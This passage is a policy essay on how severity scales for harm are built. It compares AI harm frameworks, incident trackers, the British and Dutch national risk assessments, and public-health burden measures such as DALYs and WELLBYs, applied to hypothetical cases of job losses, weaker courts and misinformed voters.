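METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this tier difficult, as OpenAI did. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the Code. For cyberattacks, it proposes a tier that a model reaches when it solves half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For weapons, a model reaches the proposed tier when it provides expert-level guidance that makes an attack with more than 100 deaths significantly more likely to succeed. For manipulation, the template suggests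 safeguards and cites two studies of persuasion, but leaves the tier blank for the company to fill in.

Anthropic has been inconsistent in public about manipulation. When it announced its compliance framework for California's law in December 2025, its list of risks included cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments adds harmful manipulation to the risks the company assesses under the same framework.

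### Anthropic's five dimensions of harm

Outside its policies on catastrophic risk, Anthropic has a broader way of thinking about harm, which it introduced in 2025. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* lists its five dimensions:

- Physical: bodily health and well-being
- Psychological: mental health and cognitive functioning
- Economic: financial consequences and property
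- Societal: communities, institutions and shared systems
- Individual autonomy: personal decisions and freedoms

In Anthropic's framework, lost jobs would be economic harm and weaker courts societal harm. Poorer public knowledge could be societal, psychological or both. Within each dimension, Anthropic considers factors such as scale, duration and reversibility. These factors suit slow harms well, because an assessor can record that a loss will last ten years and be hard to undo.

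However, the approach has no ordered classes, so it has no top class for societal harm. An assessor could describe the institutions case in detail and still not be able to say whether it is worse than the jobs case, and no description obliges Anthropic to delay a model. The approach is meant to help staff reason about potential impacts and design responses. Because this doesn't require an incident, the approach can cover diffuse harm more easily than schemes that grade reported events.

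### Scales for AI incidents

Researchers who collect reports of AI harm have gone further with grading. Their largest difficulty is that an incident has to come first.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published its AI Harm Framework to help analysts identify AI harms consistently. The framework separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no material effect. A broken leg is tangible, while a violation of democratic norms is usually intangible. CSET notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy. It left the grading of severity to future versions of the framework.

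In its application to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the analyst assigns a level to tangible harm but records only whether a violation of democratic norms occurred. An AI system that wrongly removed ten people from a voter roll would get the same answer for democratic norms as one that wrongly removed a million.

CSET's definition of AI harm is another obstacle because it requires someone to experience harm, or potential harm, that is directly linked to an AI system's behavior. In the jobs case, the direct cause of each layoff is an employer's decision. In the institutions case, officials may lose their independence through dozens of decisions in which AI played some part. An analyst could record particular decisions but would have trouble connecting the overall loss of independence to any AI system.

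MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's work to grade intangible as well as tangible harm. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident in 13 categories, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from CSET, including harm to democratic norms. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Its developers found that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. This is encouraging, but damage to public knowledge may be harder to grade than an injury, and an overall comparison could hide that difference.

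A related scale from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group, shows how demanding a top class for societal harm can be:

| Kind of harm | What "catastrophic" requires |
|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Economic loss | Economic collapse, at $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Truth and trust | Societal breakdown, up to a global breakdown of truth and trust |
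| Democracy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The institutions case falls far below the top class for democracy. Even a country that lost its democracy completely might not reach it, depending on whether "authoritarian lock-in" also has to be global. The economic class is easier to reach, at least by its dollar figure. The jobs case costs workers up to $72 billion, short of the $100 billion threshold, but the same rise in unemployment in a country twice as large would exceed it.

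The tracker's developers explained, in their account of its original ten categories for the AI Incident Database, that they do not treat a level in one category as equivalent to the same level in another. A "catastrophic" financial loss therefore need not be as bad as "catastrophic" harm to democratic norms. A loss of $100 billion, for example, is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so it is hardly comparable to the end of democracy everywhere. This limit is sensible, but it means that the scale cannot be used to decide which of two harms in different categories deserves more attention.

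The tracker also depends on someone submitting a report. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that rating incidents one at a time misses diffuse harms such as labor displacement. A new category for epistemic harm does not solve this. If a chatbot gave 10,000 people the wrong date for an election, an analyst might rate each error as negligible, and under the scale those ratings would not add up to a higher one. If a newspaper covered all the errors in one story, they might enter the database as a single, more serious incident, so the grade can depend on how a journalist groups the facts.

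The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses a looser definition. Since 2024, it has defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including violations of rights and harm to communities. A series of layoffs or of biased decisions by a court could fit. The OECD's most serious class, the AI disaster, disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Long-lasting effects can qualify, but the class has the same drawback as the UN's definition of disaster, which is that it leaves out a partial loss of judicial independence if the courts still function.

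### Recording harm before anyone reports an incident

The EU Code has separate channels for incidents and for other evidence of risk. Its incident channel works much like California's, with deadlines that depend on the type of harm. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. It has 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

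Some slow harms could be reported through this channel. The Code accepts approximate start and end dates, and a company can name an affected group instead of a single victim. If a model helped a public agency discriminate against applicants for two years, the company could report the whole period. But there is no entry for a general decline in public knowledge or for lawful job losses.

Under the second channel, companies must keep monitoring their models' effects after release, even if no incident has occurred. The European Commission's examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, public forums and research with outside scientists. When companies analyze a risk, they must also gather information that is not tied to a particular model, and the suggested methods include surveys and forecasts. Companies must generally send the EU's AI Office an updated risk report on their most capable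 models every six months.

A company could use these updates to show that its customers were cutting staff faster than it had expected, or that users increasingly relied on its chatbot for election news. Nobody would have to identify the day the harm began. But the company would first have to treat the harm as a systemic risk, and it would still be assessing only its own model. If ten companies each concluded that their contribution was too small, the AI Office could receive ten reports without a grade for the combined harm.

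## How national risk assessments grade political and social harm

A government assessing risks to a whole country can judge how bad a harm is without first dividing it among ten companies. Britain and the Netherlands both publish such assessments. British officials score emergencies but describe long-term challenges in prose. Dutch analysts grade damage to democracy and social relations on the same five-class scale as deaths, although they too leave the slowest threats ungraded.

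### British scores for emergencies

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It rates risks by likelihood and potential impact. It mainly covers acute risks, which the government defines as events severe enough to require an emergency response.

UK officials assess AI in a separate document, the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. It covers 26 long-term challenges that "erode our economy, community, way of life and/or national security". The list includes AI, disinformation, the dominance of global technology companies, climate change and plant pests. It has no separate entry for lost jobs or for the independence of courts and election officials.

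None of the 26 risks has a score. The officials say that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional, probabilistic impact assessments "less effective". Instead, they reviewed the literature on each risk, drew on workshops about possible futures, and mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. They also suggest that businesses and other organizations pick several chronic risks, write a short scenario that combines them, and trace the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years or more. In their example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms unable to defend themselves.

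The officials are right that probability is an awkward measure here, since disinformation, for example, is already widespread. That justifies dropping the likelihood score, but not the severity score. A better reason for not grading severity is that most entries on the list name a cause of change without specifying the outcome. "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" could be mild or terrible, so a single grade for the whole entry would mean very little.

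An assessor could still grade a specific outcome, such as eight years of rising unemployment. The workshops were meant to produce descriptions of possible futures, and the officials could have graded a few of them. Without grades, a reader cannot tell whether the government considers AI a more severe problem than plant pests.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to this in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to an AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss of control.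 He did not explain how that department grades severity, so it is unclear whether its register offers a way to compare harm to society with an attack.

### Five classes for every kind of damage

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts assessed more than 60 scenarios, from floods to foreign interference in politics, in its *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022). The network's core members are five research organizations and two intelligence services. It also published the guide to its method, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), under its Dutch name, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid.

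The analysts first write a scenario. Experts then judge how likely it is to occur within five years and, separately, how much damage it would do. They judge the damage by 18 impact criteria. The English list from the public health institute RIVM, one of the network's members, includes deaths and costs, but also violation of "the vitality of the Dutch economy", disruption of daily life, violation of the democratic constitutional system, and societal impact.

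Every criterion that applies to a scenario gets a class from A to E. For deaths and costs, each class begins at ten times the level of the one before:

| Class | Deaths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| A: limited | Fewer than 10 | Less than €50 million |
| B: substantial | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million |
| C: serious | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion |
| D: very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion |
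| E: catastrophic | More than 10,000 | More than €50 billion |

The network uses the term societal disruption when damage to at least one national interest reaches class C. In the attack case, 60 people die, which is only class B for deaths. That is enough deaths to count as catastrophic in California, but it is three classes below the worst on the Dutch scale. The attack might still reach class C in other ways, for instance by setting groups of citizens against each other.

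The Dutch criterion for deaths also covers harm that doesn't come from a single incident. Experts add up all the deaths an "incident or process" causes, including suicides and cancers that appear years later. A slow harm that kills people can therefore get the same grade as an explosion.

The network uses the same limits for serious injuries and chronic illness as for deaths, and chronic illness includes mental illness that lasts more than a year. In the jobs case, 250,000 more people are out of work after five years. If one in 20 of them became chronically depressed as a result, the 12,500 cases would put the criterion in class E. A diffuse harm can thus easily reach the top of a scale based on counting people. One weakness of the scale is that 12,500 cases of depression get the same grade as 12,500 deaths, which are surely worse.

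### How rising unemployment gets a grade

Lost jobs have a more direct route to a grade through the criterion for the economy's vitality. The experts estimate how far a scenario would raise unemployment and the national debt over at least two years, then look up the class:

| Rise in unemployment | Debt rises by less than 1 point | 1 to 3 points | 3 to 10 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
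| Fewer than 50,000 people | A | B | C | D |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | B | C | D | E |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | C | D | D | E |
| More than 200,000 | D | D | E | E |

The points are percentage points of debt relative to national income. If the affected industries produce more than a tenth of national income and the disruption lasts at least a month, the experts raise the result by one class.

The network based the limits on Dutch economic history since the 1950s. Debt and unemployment both rose sharply after the second oil crisis, at the start of the Great Recession and during the euro crisis. Unemployment also rose in the early 1990s and around the dot-com crash, but the government was putting its finances in order at the time, so the network judged that the public sector was becoming more resilient. Smaller movements are normal and belong in class A. Tying the classes to periods that economists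 already recognize as bad is a useful way to set limits for a slow harm.

In the jobs case, unemployment rises by 50,000 people a year. After two years the total is 100,000, on the border between classes B and C. After five years it is 250,000, which is class D even if the national debt doesn't rise. If the affected industries are large enough, the result is class E. The grade depends heavily on the period the experts choose, for which the guide sets a minimum but no maximum.

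The class also depends on the baseline, because the experts count only the increase that the scenario causes. If half of the 250,000 people would have lost their jobs even without AI, the figure is 125,000 and the class falls to C before any correction. The limits are numbers of people in the Netherlands, so a smaller country that used the table, such as the hypothetical one, would need to lower them.

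The criterion suits automation better than may have been intended. Its example causes include mass strikes, the collapse of the euro area and the loss of export markets, all of which reduce production. Firms that replace workers with AI may instead produce more, and the extra tax revenue might even reduce the national debt. The cost criterion could miss much of the harm from automation because, for businesses, it mainly measures lost production and damaged property. But the table has separate rows for unemployment, so the loss of more than 200,000 jobs would still count as very serious in a growing economy.

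The table leaves out what happens to the people affected, so it gives the same class whether they each spend a few months between jobs or never work again, provided the total stays the same.

### The democracy criterion, step by step

Most of the national interest in democracy lies in things that nobody can count. The network's guide concedes that its criteria for social and political stability don't measure units in the way that those for deaths and costs do. They are meant to predict what may happen to society. The experts still follow a fixed procedure, which for democracy has four steps:

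1. They decide which of five parts of the democratic system the scenario damages: political representation, public administration, public order and security, the independent judiciary, or constitutional rights and freedoms.
2. They judge whether the damage to each affected part is limited or considerable.
3. They work out the overall extent. It is "considerable" if at least half of the affected parts have considerable damage, "limited" if none has, and "medium" in all other cases.
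4. They look up the class and apply two corrections.

| Overall extent | 1 or 2 parts affected | 3 or 4 parts | All 5 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Medium | Not possible | C | D |
| Considerable | C | D | E |

"Medium" is impossible for one or two parts, because a single part with considerable damage is already at least half.

The first correction raises the class by one if the damage is limited but lasts more than six months in every affected part. The second makes the class E instead of D if four parts are affected and all have considerable damage.

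Damage counts only if it is structural. This includes subversion, even if its effects appear only later, but not a protest that closes a courthouse for an afternoon. Possible causes include bribery, threats, disinformation, political pressure on judges, and a loss of confidence among a substantial part of the population.

The line between limited and considerable damage matters most, because crossing it can move a single institution from class A to class C. The guide treats damage to the courts as considerable if it affects a large part of the judiciary, if judges' integrity is in doubt at every level, or if large parts of the population set up their own system of justice. Damage is also considerable if a large share of elected representatives publicly question judges' work or make decisions incompatible with the separation of powers.

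These tests are concrete enough for two experts to argue about the same facts. They are also politically sensitive, because an elected politician may have good reasons to criticize judges, and an expert who applied the test literally could treat ordinary criticism as damage to democracy.

The institutions case is a six-year decline in the independence of courts and election officials. It affects two parts of the system, the judiciary and public administration. If the damage to both is limited, the table gives class A, and the correction for duration raises it to B. The result is class C if officials also make it harder for some citizens to vote, which affects constitutional rights too, or if the damage to the courts alone is considerable.

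The case therefore gets a B or a C, which is at least as high as the class for 60 deaths. To assign that grade, the experts would need to know what had happened in the courts as well as how far the index of independence had fallen. The fall of 0.15 might mean that a few judges have lost all their independence or that every judge has lost a little, and the guide treats those situations differently.

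The knowledge case fits less well, because none of the 18 criteria is about what people know. The criterion for daily life covers access to news, but only when the internet, television or telephones fail, so it doesn't apply to voters who can read the news but come away with false beliefs. Under the democracy criterion, experts could argue that poorly informed voters impair political representation. They would then grade the harm as limited damage to one part of the system, which is class A, or class B after six months. They could also decide that the criterion doesn't apply, since people still vote and parliament still works.

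The procedure has two further weaknesses. First, it gives more weight to the breadth of damage than to its depth. If a government abolished judicial independence completely but left everything else intact, the result would be class C, the same as for considerable but incomplete damage, although the loss would probably spread to other parts of the system and raise the grade. Second, the procedure gives little weight to duration. Limited damage goes up one class after six months but no further, even after 20 years, and considerable damage does not go up a class however long it lasts.

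### Social impact and the moving baseline

The criterion for social impact has no indicators to add up. Experts compare the expected emotions, behavior and consequences with a description of each class:

- Class A: public indignation, negative media coverage and unrest on social media
- Class B: fear, anger or apathy in some groups, with temporary unrest, more polarization and less solidarity
- Class C: widespread fear, anger or apathy, with groups that reject each other's values, withdraw from society or take the law into their own hands
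- Class D: open hostility, intimidation and violence, including political murders
- Class E: hostility on a large scale, with a series of attacks and several groups directly opposed to each other

If people's emotions indicate one class and their behavior another, assessors use the class that matches the behavior. People can be angry without attacking anyone, and the guide adds that anger may also lead to solidarity or a peaceful demonstration. This rule is sensible, but it makes the criterion better at grading conflict than less visible decline, because a population that gradually stops caring whether the news is true might do nothing an observer would notice.

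How the network treats the baseline is a bigger problem for diffuse harm. The network recognizes that a society becomes unstable mainly through long-term processes, yet it wants experts to grade "game changing" incidents or crises, which significantly alter the course society was already on. In its example, the police shoot somebody from an ethnic minority, which triggers a riot whose underlying causes are discrimination and segregation. The network wants experts to assess whether the shooting and the reaction to it permanently change relations between groups, for example by giving minorities further evidence of discrimination.

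This rule works well for a single incident because it keeps experts from blaming one shooting for decades of segregation. But if AI slowly increases distrust between citizens over ten years, assessors can come to treat the increase as part of the expected course and leave it out of the assessment. To measure AI's effect, they would need a baseline without the AI system. The guide may leave some room for this, because it lets experts grade a described "phenomenon" as well as a scenario.

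### How experts graded political subversion

In its *Themarapportage ongewenste inmenging en beïnvloeding democratische rechtsstaat* (2022), a report on threats to the democratic state, the network applied the democracy criterion to a scenario of covert Chinese influence. In it, Dutch dredging companies win a huge contract to raise a Pacific island above the rising sea. Chinese investors are funding the project, and the United States presses the Dutch government to stop the companies because it fears that China will gain a strategic port.

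China responds with a social media campaign that presents the Dutch as unwilling to help victims of climate change. Hackers, perhaps linked to China, exploit a flaw in electric car charging points and cause small power cuts. When the Dutch government refuses an export license, China boycotts some Dutch products. Some citizens permanently lose confidence in Dutch politics, and others begin to shun and intimidate people of Chinese descent.

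The experts graded the scenario as follows on some of the main criteria:

| Criterion | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | A | A dissident might be killed, but fewer than ten people would die |
| Costs | C | Mainly the boycott |
| Vitality of the economy | A | Little effect on output or unemployment |
| Daily life | A | Brief power cuts that affect few people |
| Democratic system | C | Pressure on politicians, officials and citizens for more than six months |
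| Social impact | B | Polarization, large demonstrations and stigma |

For democracy, they found limited damage to three parts of the system, which is graded class B, and raised the grade by one class because the damage would last more than six months. They did not expect a fundamental violation of the democratic system.

The network's explanation is slightly inconsistent, because the network describes the damage to political representation as great but then counts it as limited. The difference doesn't matter here. If one of the three parts had considerable damage, the overall extent would be medium and the class would still be C, without any correction for duration. An outsider can check this because the network published its reasons.

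The scenario also shows that the Dutch method can grade lawful behavior. China invests, finances researchers and promotes its political system, all of which may be legal. The network describes such influence as a "latent" threat that may consist of many small activities, none of which has to harm national security by itself. Over time, one country can become dependent on another almost without noticing. This is close to the definition of a diffuse harm, except that a foreign government intends it, while AI can harm public knowledge or courts without anyone intending it.

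A second scenario in the same report involves AI more directly. Russia exploits a dispute over migration, and a fabricated video appears to show the Dutch prime minister, the health minister and a leading adviser blaming migrants for a rise in coronavirus infections. By the time the government confirms that the video is a deepfake, people are attacking mosques with petrol bombs. The network's national assessment rates this scenario "very likely" and its overall impact "serious".

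That assessment combines the grades for each scenario into an overall impact rating. Polarization around conspiracy theories is rated "serious", the same as several terrorist attacks or an accident at the Borssele nuclear power plant, while an attack by a lone terrorist is rated only "limited". Scenarios about polarization and extremism got their highest grades mainly on the criteria for democracy and social impact. They would cause few deaths and injuries, so most of them would have ranked near the bottom on a scale that counted only casualties.

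The experts graded political harm, but they gave none of the 18 scenarios about polarization, extremism, terrorism, foreign subversion and organized crime an overall rating above "serious". The scenarios with the greatest impact in the whole assessment are flooding from the sea and a pandemic like COVID-19.

### Slow threats and AI in the Dutch assessment

The scenarios look only five years ahead. The network also considered latent threats that might become serious over 10 to 20 years, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which it calls a "silent assassin". It described these threats but did not grade their impact. In this respect the Dutch approach resembles the British one. A 15-year decline in public knowledge would probably also be described but not graded, unless somebody wrote a scenario about its worst five years.

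The network recognizes that separate scenarios can understate a larger threat. It notes that an apparently isolated event may look quite different once analysts discover that it belongs to a wider campaign, so it discusses several Russian operations together. AI scenarios could have a similar problem. If experts graded a biased court system, a wave of layoffs and a confused electorate in separate scenarios, they might miss that the layoffs had reduced trust in the courts, or that confused voters had elected politicians who weakened the courts further.

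AI is not one of the assessment's nine themes, which include cyber threats, economic threats and infectious diseases. The experts met in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They thought Russia was probably less able to make convincing deepfakes than the scenario suggested, but AI progress has since made that judgment outdated. Even so, the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that the 2022 assessment and the security strategy based on it remain the government-wide framework.

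The assessment's age is a much bigger problem for its likelihood estimates than for its severity scale. A court that has lost its independence is in the same condition whether the cause is a bribe, a threat or software that judges no longer know how to question. The guide doesn't mention reliance on software as a cause, but the causes it lists are only examples, so the network could grade such a case with its present criteria. Its analysts would first have to write a scenario in which nobody attacks the courts, because none of the 18 scenarios about political threats and crime takes that form.

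## Burden measures from public health

While the Dutch scale counts the people harmed without weighing how much each has lost, public health researchers count the years of healthy life lost. This lets them compare a condition that slightly impairs millions of people with one that kills a few thousand, and it captures harms that rarely appear in death statistics.

Anxiety disorders, for example, cause a large loss of health although few people die of them. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates health losses in 204 countries and territories. Its latest results, which Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025) published in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, put the world's loss in 2023 at 2.80 billion years of healthy life, about 35% from living with ill health and the rest from early death. *Burden of anxiety disorders in Colombia* reports, from the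 same study, that mental disorders accounted for 171 million years, with a plausible range of 127 million to 228 million. Anxiety disorders contributed more to this than any other mental disorder and ranked 11th among 304 causes of lost health.

### How the DALY works

The study's unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which the World Bank introduced in 1993. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or ill health. It has two parts:

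- DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability
- Years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy
- Years lived with disability = people with the condition × disability weight × years they live with it

Analysts calculate the years of life lost for each age at death and the years lived with disability for each level of severity, then add them all up. The global study sets remaining life expectancy at each age to the highest recorded in any country, as Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. A death at 45 therefore counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one.

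The disability weight runs from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss as bad as death. Researchers used to ask panels of health professionals to set the weights. They now survey the general public, in a procedure that *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes:

1. Researchers describe each condition in everyday language, in 35 words or fewer.
2. Respondents read two descriptions at a time and choose the healthier person.
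3. A statistical model turns the choices into distances. If nearly everyone chooses the same person, the two conditions are far apart, and if respondents split evenly, they are close together.
4. Respondents also compare programs that save lives with programs that prevent illness, which fixes the distances on the scale from 0 to 1. If preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong illness seems as valuable as preventing 1,000 early deaths, the weight is about 0.5.

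Disability weights vary between populations. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports that when 37,318 people in Japan answered the same kinds of questions used to set the global weights, about a quarter of the resulting weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town that also produced significantly different weights. A DALY total is therefore less precise than it looks, although an error of a factor of two matters less when the harms being compared differ by a factor of a hundred.

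### The attack in DALYs

In the attack case, 60 people die. If each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the attack costs 60 × 40 = 2,400 DALYs. To find how many cases of anxiety would cost as much, an assessor divides 2,400 by the weight for a year of anxiety. Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues (2023) give the weights in *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment*:

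| Severity of anxiety | Disability weight | Year-long cases that equal 60 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.030 | 80,000 |
| Moderate | 0.133 | About 18,000 |
| Severe | 0.523 | About 4,600 |

In a country of 10 million people, 80,000 is fewer than one person in a hundred. The weight for mild anxiety could plausibly be from 0.018 to 0.046, so the true number could be from about 52,000 to 133,000. But if a technology gave one person in 50 a year of mild anxiety, the loss would exceed that of the attack even at the lowest weight.

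DALYs also correct the weakness in the Dutch scale. If 12,500 people had an illness as disabling as moderate anxiety for two years, they would lose 3,325 years of healthy life. If they instead died with 40 years left to live, they would lose 500,000.

The burden of an illness depends on both its cause and how well a society copes with it. Santomauro and colleagues estimated an average disability weight of 0.141 for Australians with anxiety disorders in a 1997 survey, some of whom had received treatment. The weight would have been 0.188 if none had been treated, and 0.056 if all had received the best treatment. The same cases would impose a third more burden in a country with no treatment than they did in Australia. The global study took its split between mild, moderate and severe anxiety from this one survey, so it probably underestimates the burden in poorer countries.

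Discounting, which gives less weight to years lost later, makes slow harms look smaller. Early DALY estimates discounted future years. The Global Burden of Disease study has stopped doing this, but economists who compare the costs and benefits of treatments often still do. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a healthy year lost 20 years from now counts as only 0.55 of a year lost today.

### Noy's life-years index

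DALYs leave out wrecked homes and lost savings. Ilan Noy, an economist at Victoria University of Wellington, proposed an index that includes them in *A non-monetary global measure of the direct impact of natural disasters*. In simplified form, the index is:

Life-years lost = L + I + D

- L, for deaths, is life expectancy minus age at death, added up over everyone who died.
- I, for injury and disruption, is the number of people affected × the loss of welfare per year × the years until life returns to normal, with an addition for permanent disability.
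- D, for damage, is k × (financial damage ÷ average annual income).

D converts money into the human effort needed to replace what the disaster destroyed. The factor k is a fraction because people spend only part of their lives working. Dividing by local income also helps keep rich countries from dominating the comparison. According to PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, they dominate any comparison in dollars because their buildings cost more.

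Noy (2015) applied the index to two disasters from 2011. New Zealand lost 180,000 life-years in the Christchurch earthquakes, and Thailand lost 2,644,000 in the floods around Bangkok. Thailand had about 15 times as many people, so the average loss per person was about the same. New Zealanders lost around 15 days each on average (Victoria University of Wellington, 2015), while residents of the Canterbury region, which includes Christchurch, lost about 150 days each (*New measure evaluates human impact of Canterbury quake*, 2015).

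The worst of the earthquakes killed 185 people. Even if each of them lost 50 years, their deaths account for about 9,000 of the 180,000 life-years. The rest came from injury, disruption and damage, so a severity scale based on deaths would have missed about 95% of the loss as Noy measures it.

The index also applies to the hypothetical scheme in which an AI system tricks 5 million people into paying $250 each. If average income is $40,000, the $1.25 billion they lose equals 31,250 years of income. If k is a quarter, the loss is about 7,800 life-years, more than three times the loss in the attack. This somewhat overstates the damage to society, because the money goes to the thief instead of being destroyed, as property is in an earthquake.

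*A Comprehensive Measure of Lifeyears Lost due to COVID-19 in 2020* (Doan and Noy, 2021) extended the index to a harm that lasted much longer than an earthquake. Because the pandemic did not destroy buildings, the paper measured economic loss by the fall in national output. With this measure, the economic part of the index would be zero for job displacement if automation raised output, as it may. Yet workers in the jobs case lose up to $72 billion in wages over eight years, or 450,000 life-years with the same assumptions.

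PreventionWeb notes that the relative weights of deaths, injuries and damage are also debatable. A higher k makes theft and unemployment count for more relative to deaths, and no experiment can show which k is right.

### The WELLBY

A WELLBY, or well-being year, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, lasting one year. To find the total loss, an assessor multiplies the number of people by the average fall in their scores and by the number of years. In principle, the measure covers anything that makes people less satisfied with their lives, including loneliness, insecurity and lost status, whether or not it makes them ill.

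Frijters and Krekel (2022) explain how to compare WELLBYs with years of healthy life. A very healthy person usually reports life satisfaction of about 8. People are indifferent between living and not living when their life satisfaction is around 2, although the UK Treasury uses 1. A year of good health is therefore worth 6 or 7 WELLBYs. With the Treasury's figure, the attack causes a loss of 2,400 × 7 = 16,800 WELLBYs.

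The Treasury also puts a price on the WELLBY so that officials can compare a policy's benefits with its costs. According to the consultancy blog *Social impact made simpler*, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 in 2019 prices. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury derived the lower figure from the value it already placed on a year of good health, and the upper one from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. At the central value, the loss of life in the attack comes to about £218 million.

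The conversion is linear, so a fall from 9 to 8 counts the same as a fall from 3 to 2. Anyone who thinks it is worse to harm people who are already miserable would have to add a weight for that.

Spread over 10 million people, a loss of 16,800 WELLBYs is an average fall of less than 0.002 points for one year, which is too small for an ordinary survey to detect. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 2 points, a survey of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.04 points, so the combined loss from more than 20 such attacks could go undetected.

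Frijters and Krekel instead recommend predicting the change in life satisfaction from the best available causal studies and comparing it with the status quo. For example, an assessor could study people whose welfare benefits an AI system had wrongly stopped, a harm that a national survey might not detect. If their satisfaction fell by half a point for a year compared with similar people who kept their benefits, 40,000 such cases would amount to a loss of 20,000 WELLBYs, slightly more than the loss from the attack.

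### Courts, voters and adaptation

Disability weights cover only losses of health, so there is no weight for a court losing its independence. Researchers derive the weights from surveys in which respondents judge which of two people is healthier, and since 2010 they have deliberately kept stigma and quality of life out of the question. If a corrupt judge wrongly imprisons someone who then becomes depressed, the DALY total includes the depression but not the lost freedom. The institutions case could therefore produce almost zero DALYs, and so could the knowledge case, because a false belief about an election is not an illness.

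The WELLBY covers more, but it captures a loss only if people notice it and continue to mind it. Turner and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people who become paraplegic. They suffer badly at first, then gradually adapt and pay less attention to their disability. This adaptation is usually good, and a measure that records it is accurate. If people with a disability are satisfied with their lives, outsiders should not insist that they are miserable.

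Adapting to a weakened court is different, because people who get used to it still lack the protection it once gave. Suppose that in the institutions case average life satisfaction falls by 0.2 points in the first year, while the government's pressure on judges is in the news, and then recovers. The country loses 2 million WELLBYs that year and none in the next five, even though the courts are at their weakest in the sixth year. Misinformed voters may not lose any WELLBYs at all, since people who don't know they are wrong have no reason to feel worse.

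An assessor could try to estimate the later harm to people from weaker courts. Suppose weaker courts raise everyone's yearly risk of an unjust ruling by one in 1,000, and such a ruling lowers a person's satisfaction by 2 points for three years. The expected loss is then 60,000 WELLBYs for each year the courts remain weak. This treats courts rather like insurance, which has value even in years when nobody makes a claim. But the estimate requires a causal link from the index of judicial independence to actual rulings, and leaves out the interest that Smuha thinks everyone has in an honest justice system.

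Turner and colleagues mention another alternative, the capability approach, which considers what people are free to do and be. It would count losing the chance of a fair hearing as a harm even to someone who never goes to court and feels content. But somebody would have to decide which freedoms matter and how much, so the result might look more like the Dutch list of criteria than a single total.

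### Can many small losses outweigh a death?

In the theft scheme, each victim loses about 14 hours on Noy's index, and together they lose more than three times as much as the 60 people who die in the attack. Many people will find this hard to accept. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which discusses how to compare harms under laws such as the EU AI Act, notes that simple addition treats a harm of 1 to one person as identical to a harm of 1 to another. The aggregation objection goes further and holds that some harms are too small to outweigh a death, however many people suffer them.

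In 2006 a Dutch advisory council on health care built this idea into a proposal, which Voorhoeve (2020) analyzes in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*. The council wanted no public funding for treating conditions that burden a person by less than 0.1 DALY a year, such as a fungal toenail infection that affects roughly a quarter of Europeans. It would add up larger burdens, giving extra weight to the worst. To avert one DALY, the health system would pay at most €80,000 multiplied by the condition's yearly burden per person in DALYs.

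In Voorhoeve's example, saving a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years averts 60 DALYs valued at €80,000 each, which justifies spending €4.8 million. Erectile dysfunction has a yearly burden of 0.1, so averting a DALY from it is valued at only €8,000. Curing 600 men of it for ten years averts 600 DALYs and also justifies spending €4.8 million. If every DALY had the same value, curing 60 men for ten years would justify that spending.

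Voorhoeve defends the general form of this proposal with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which he first set out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Weaker claims count only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count on each side and satisfies those on the side with the larger total.

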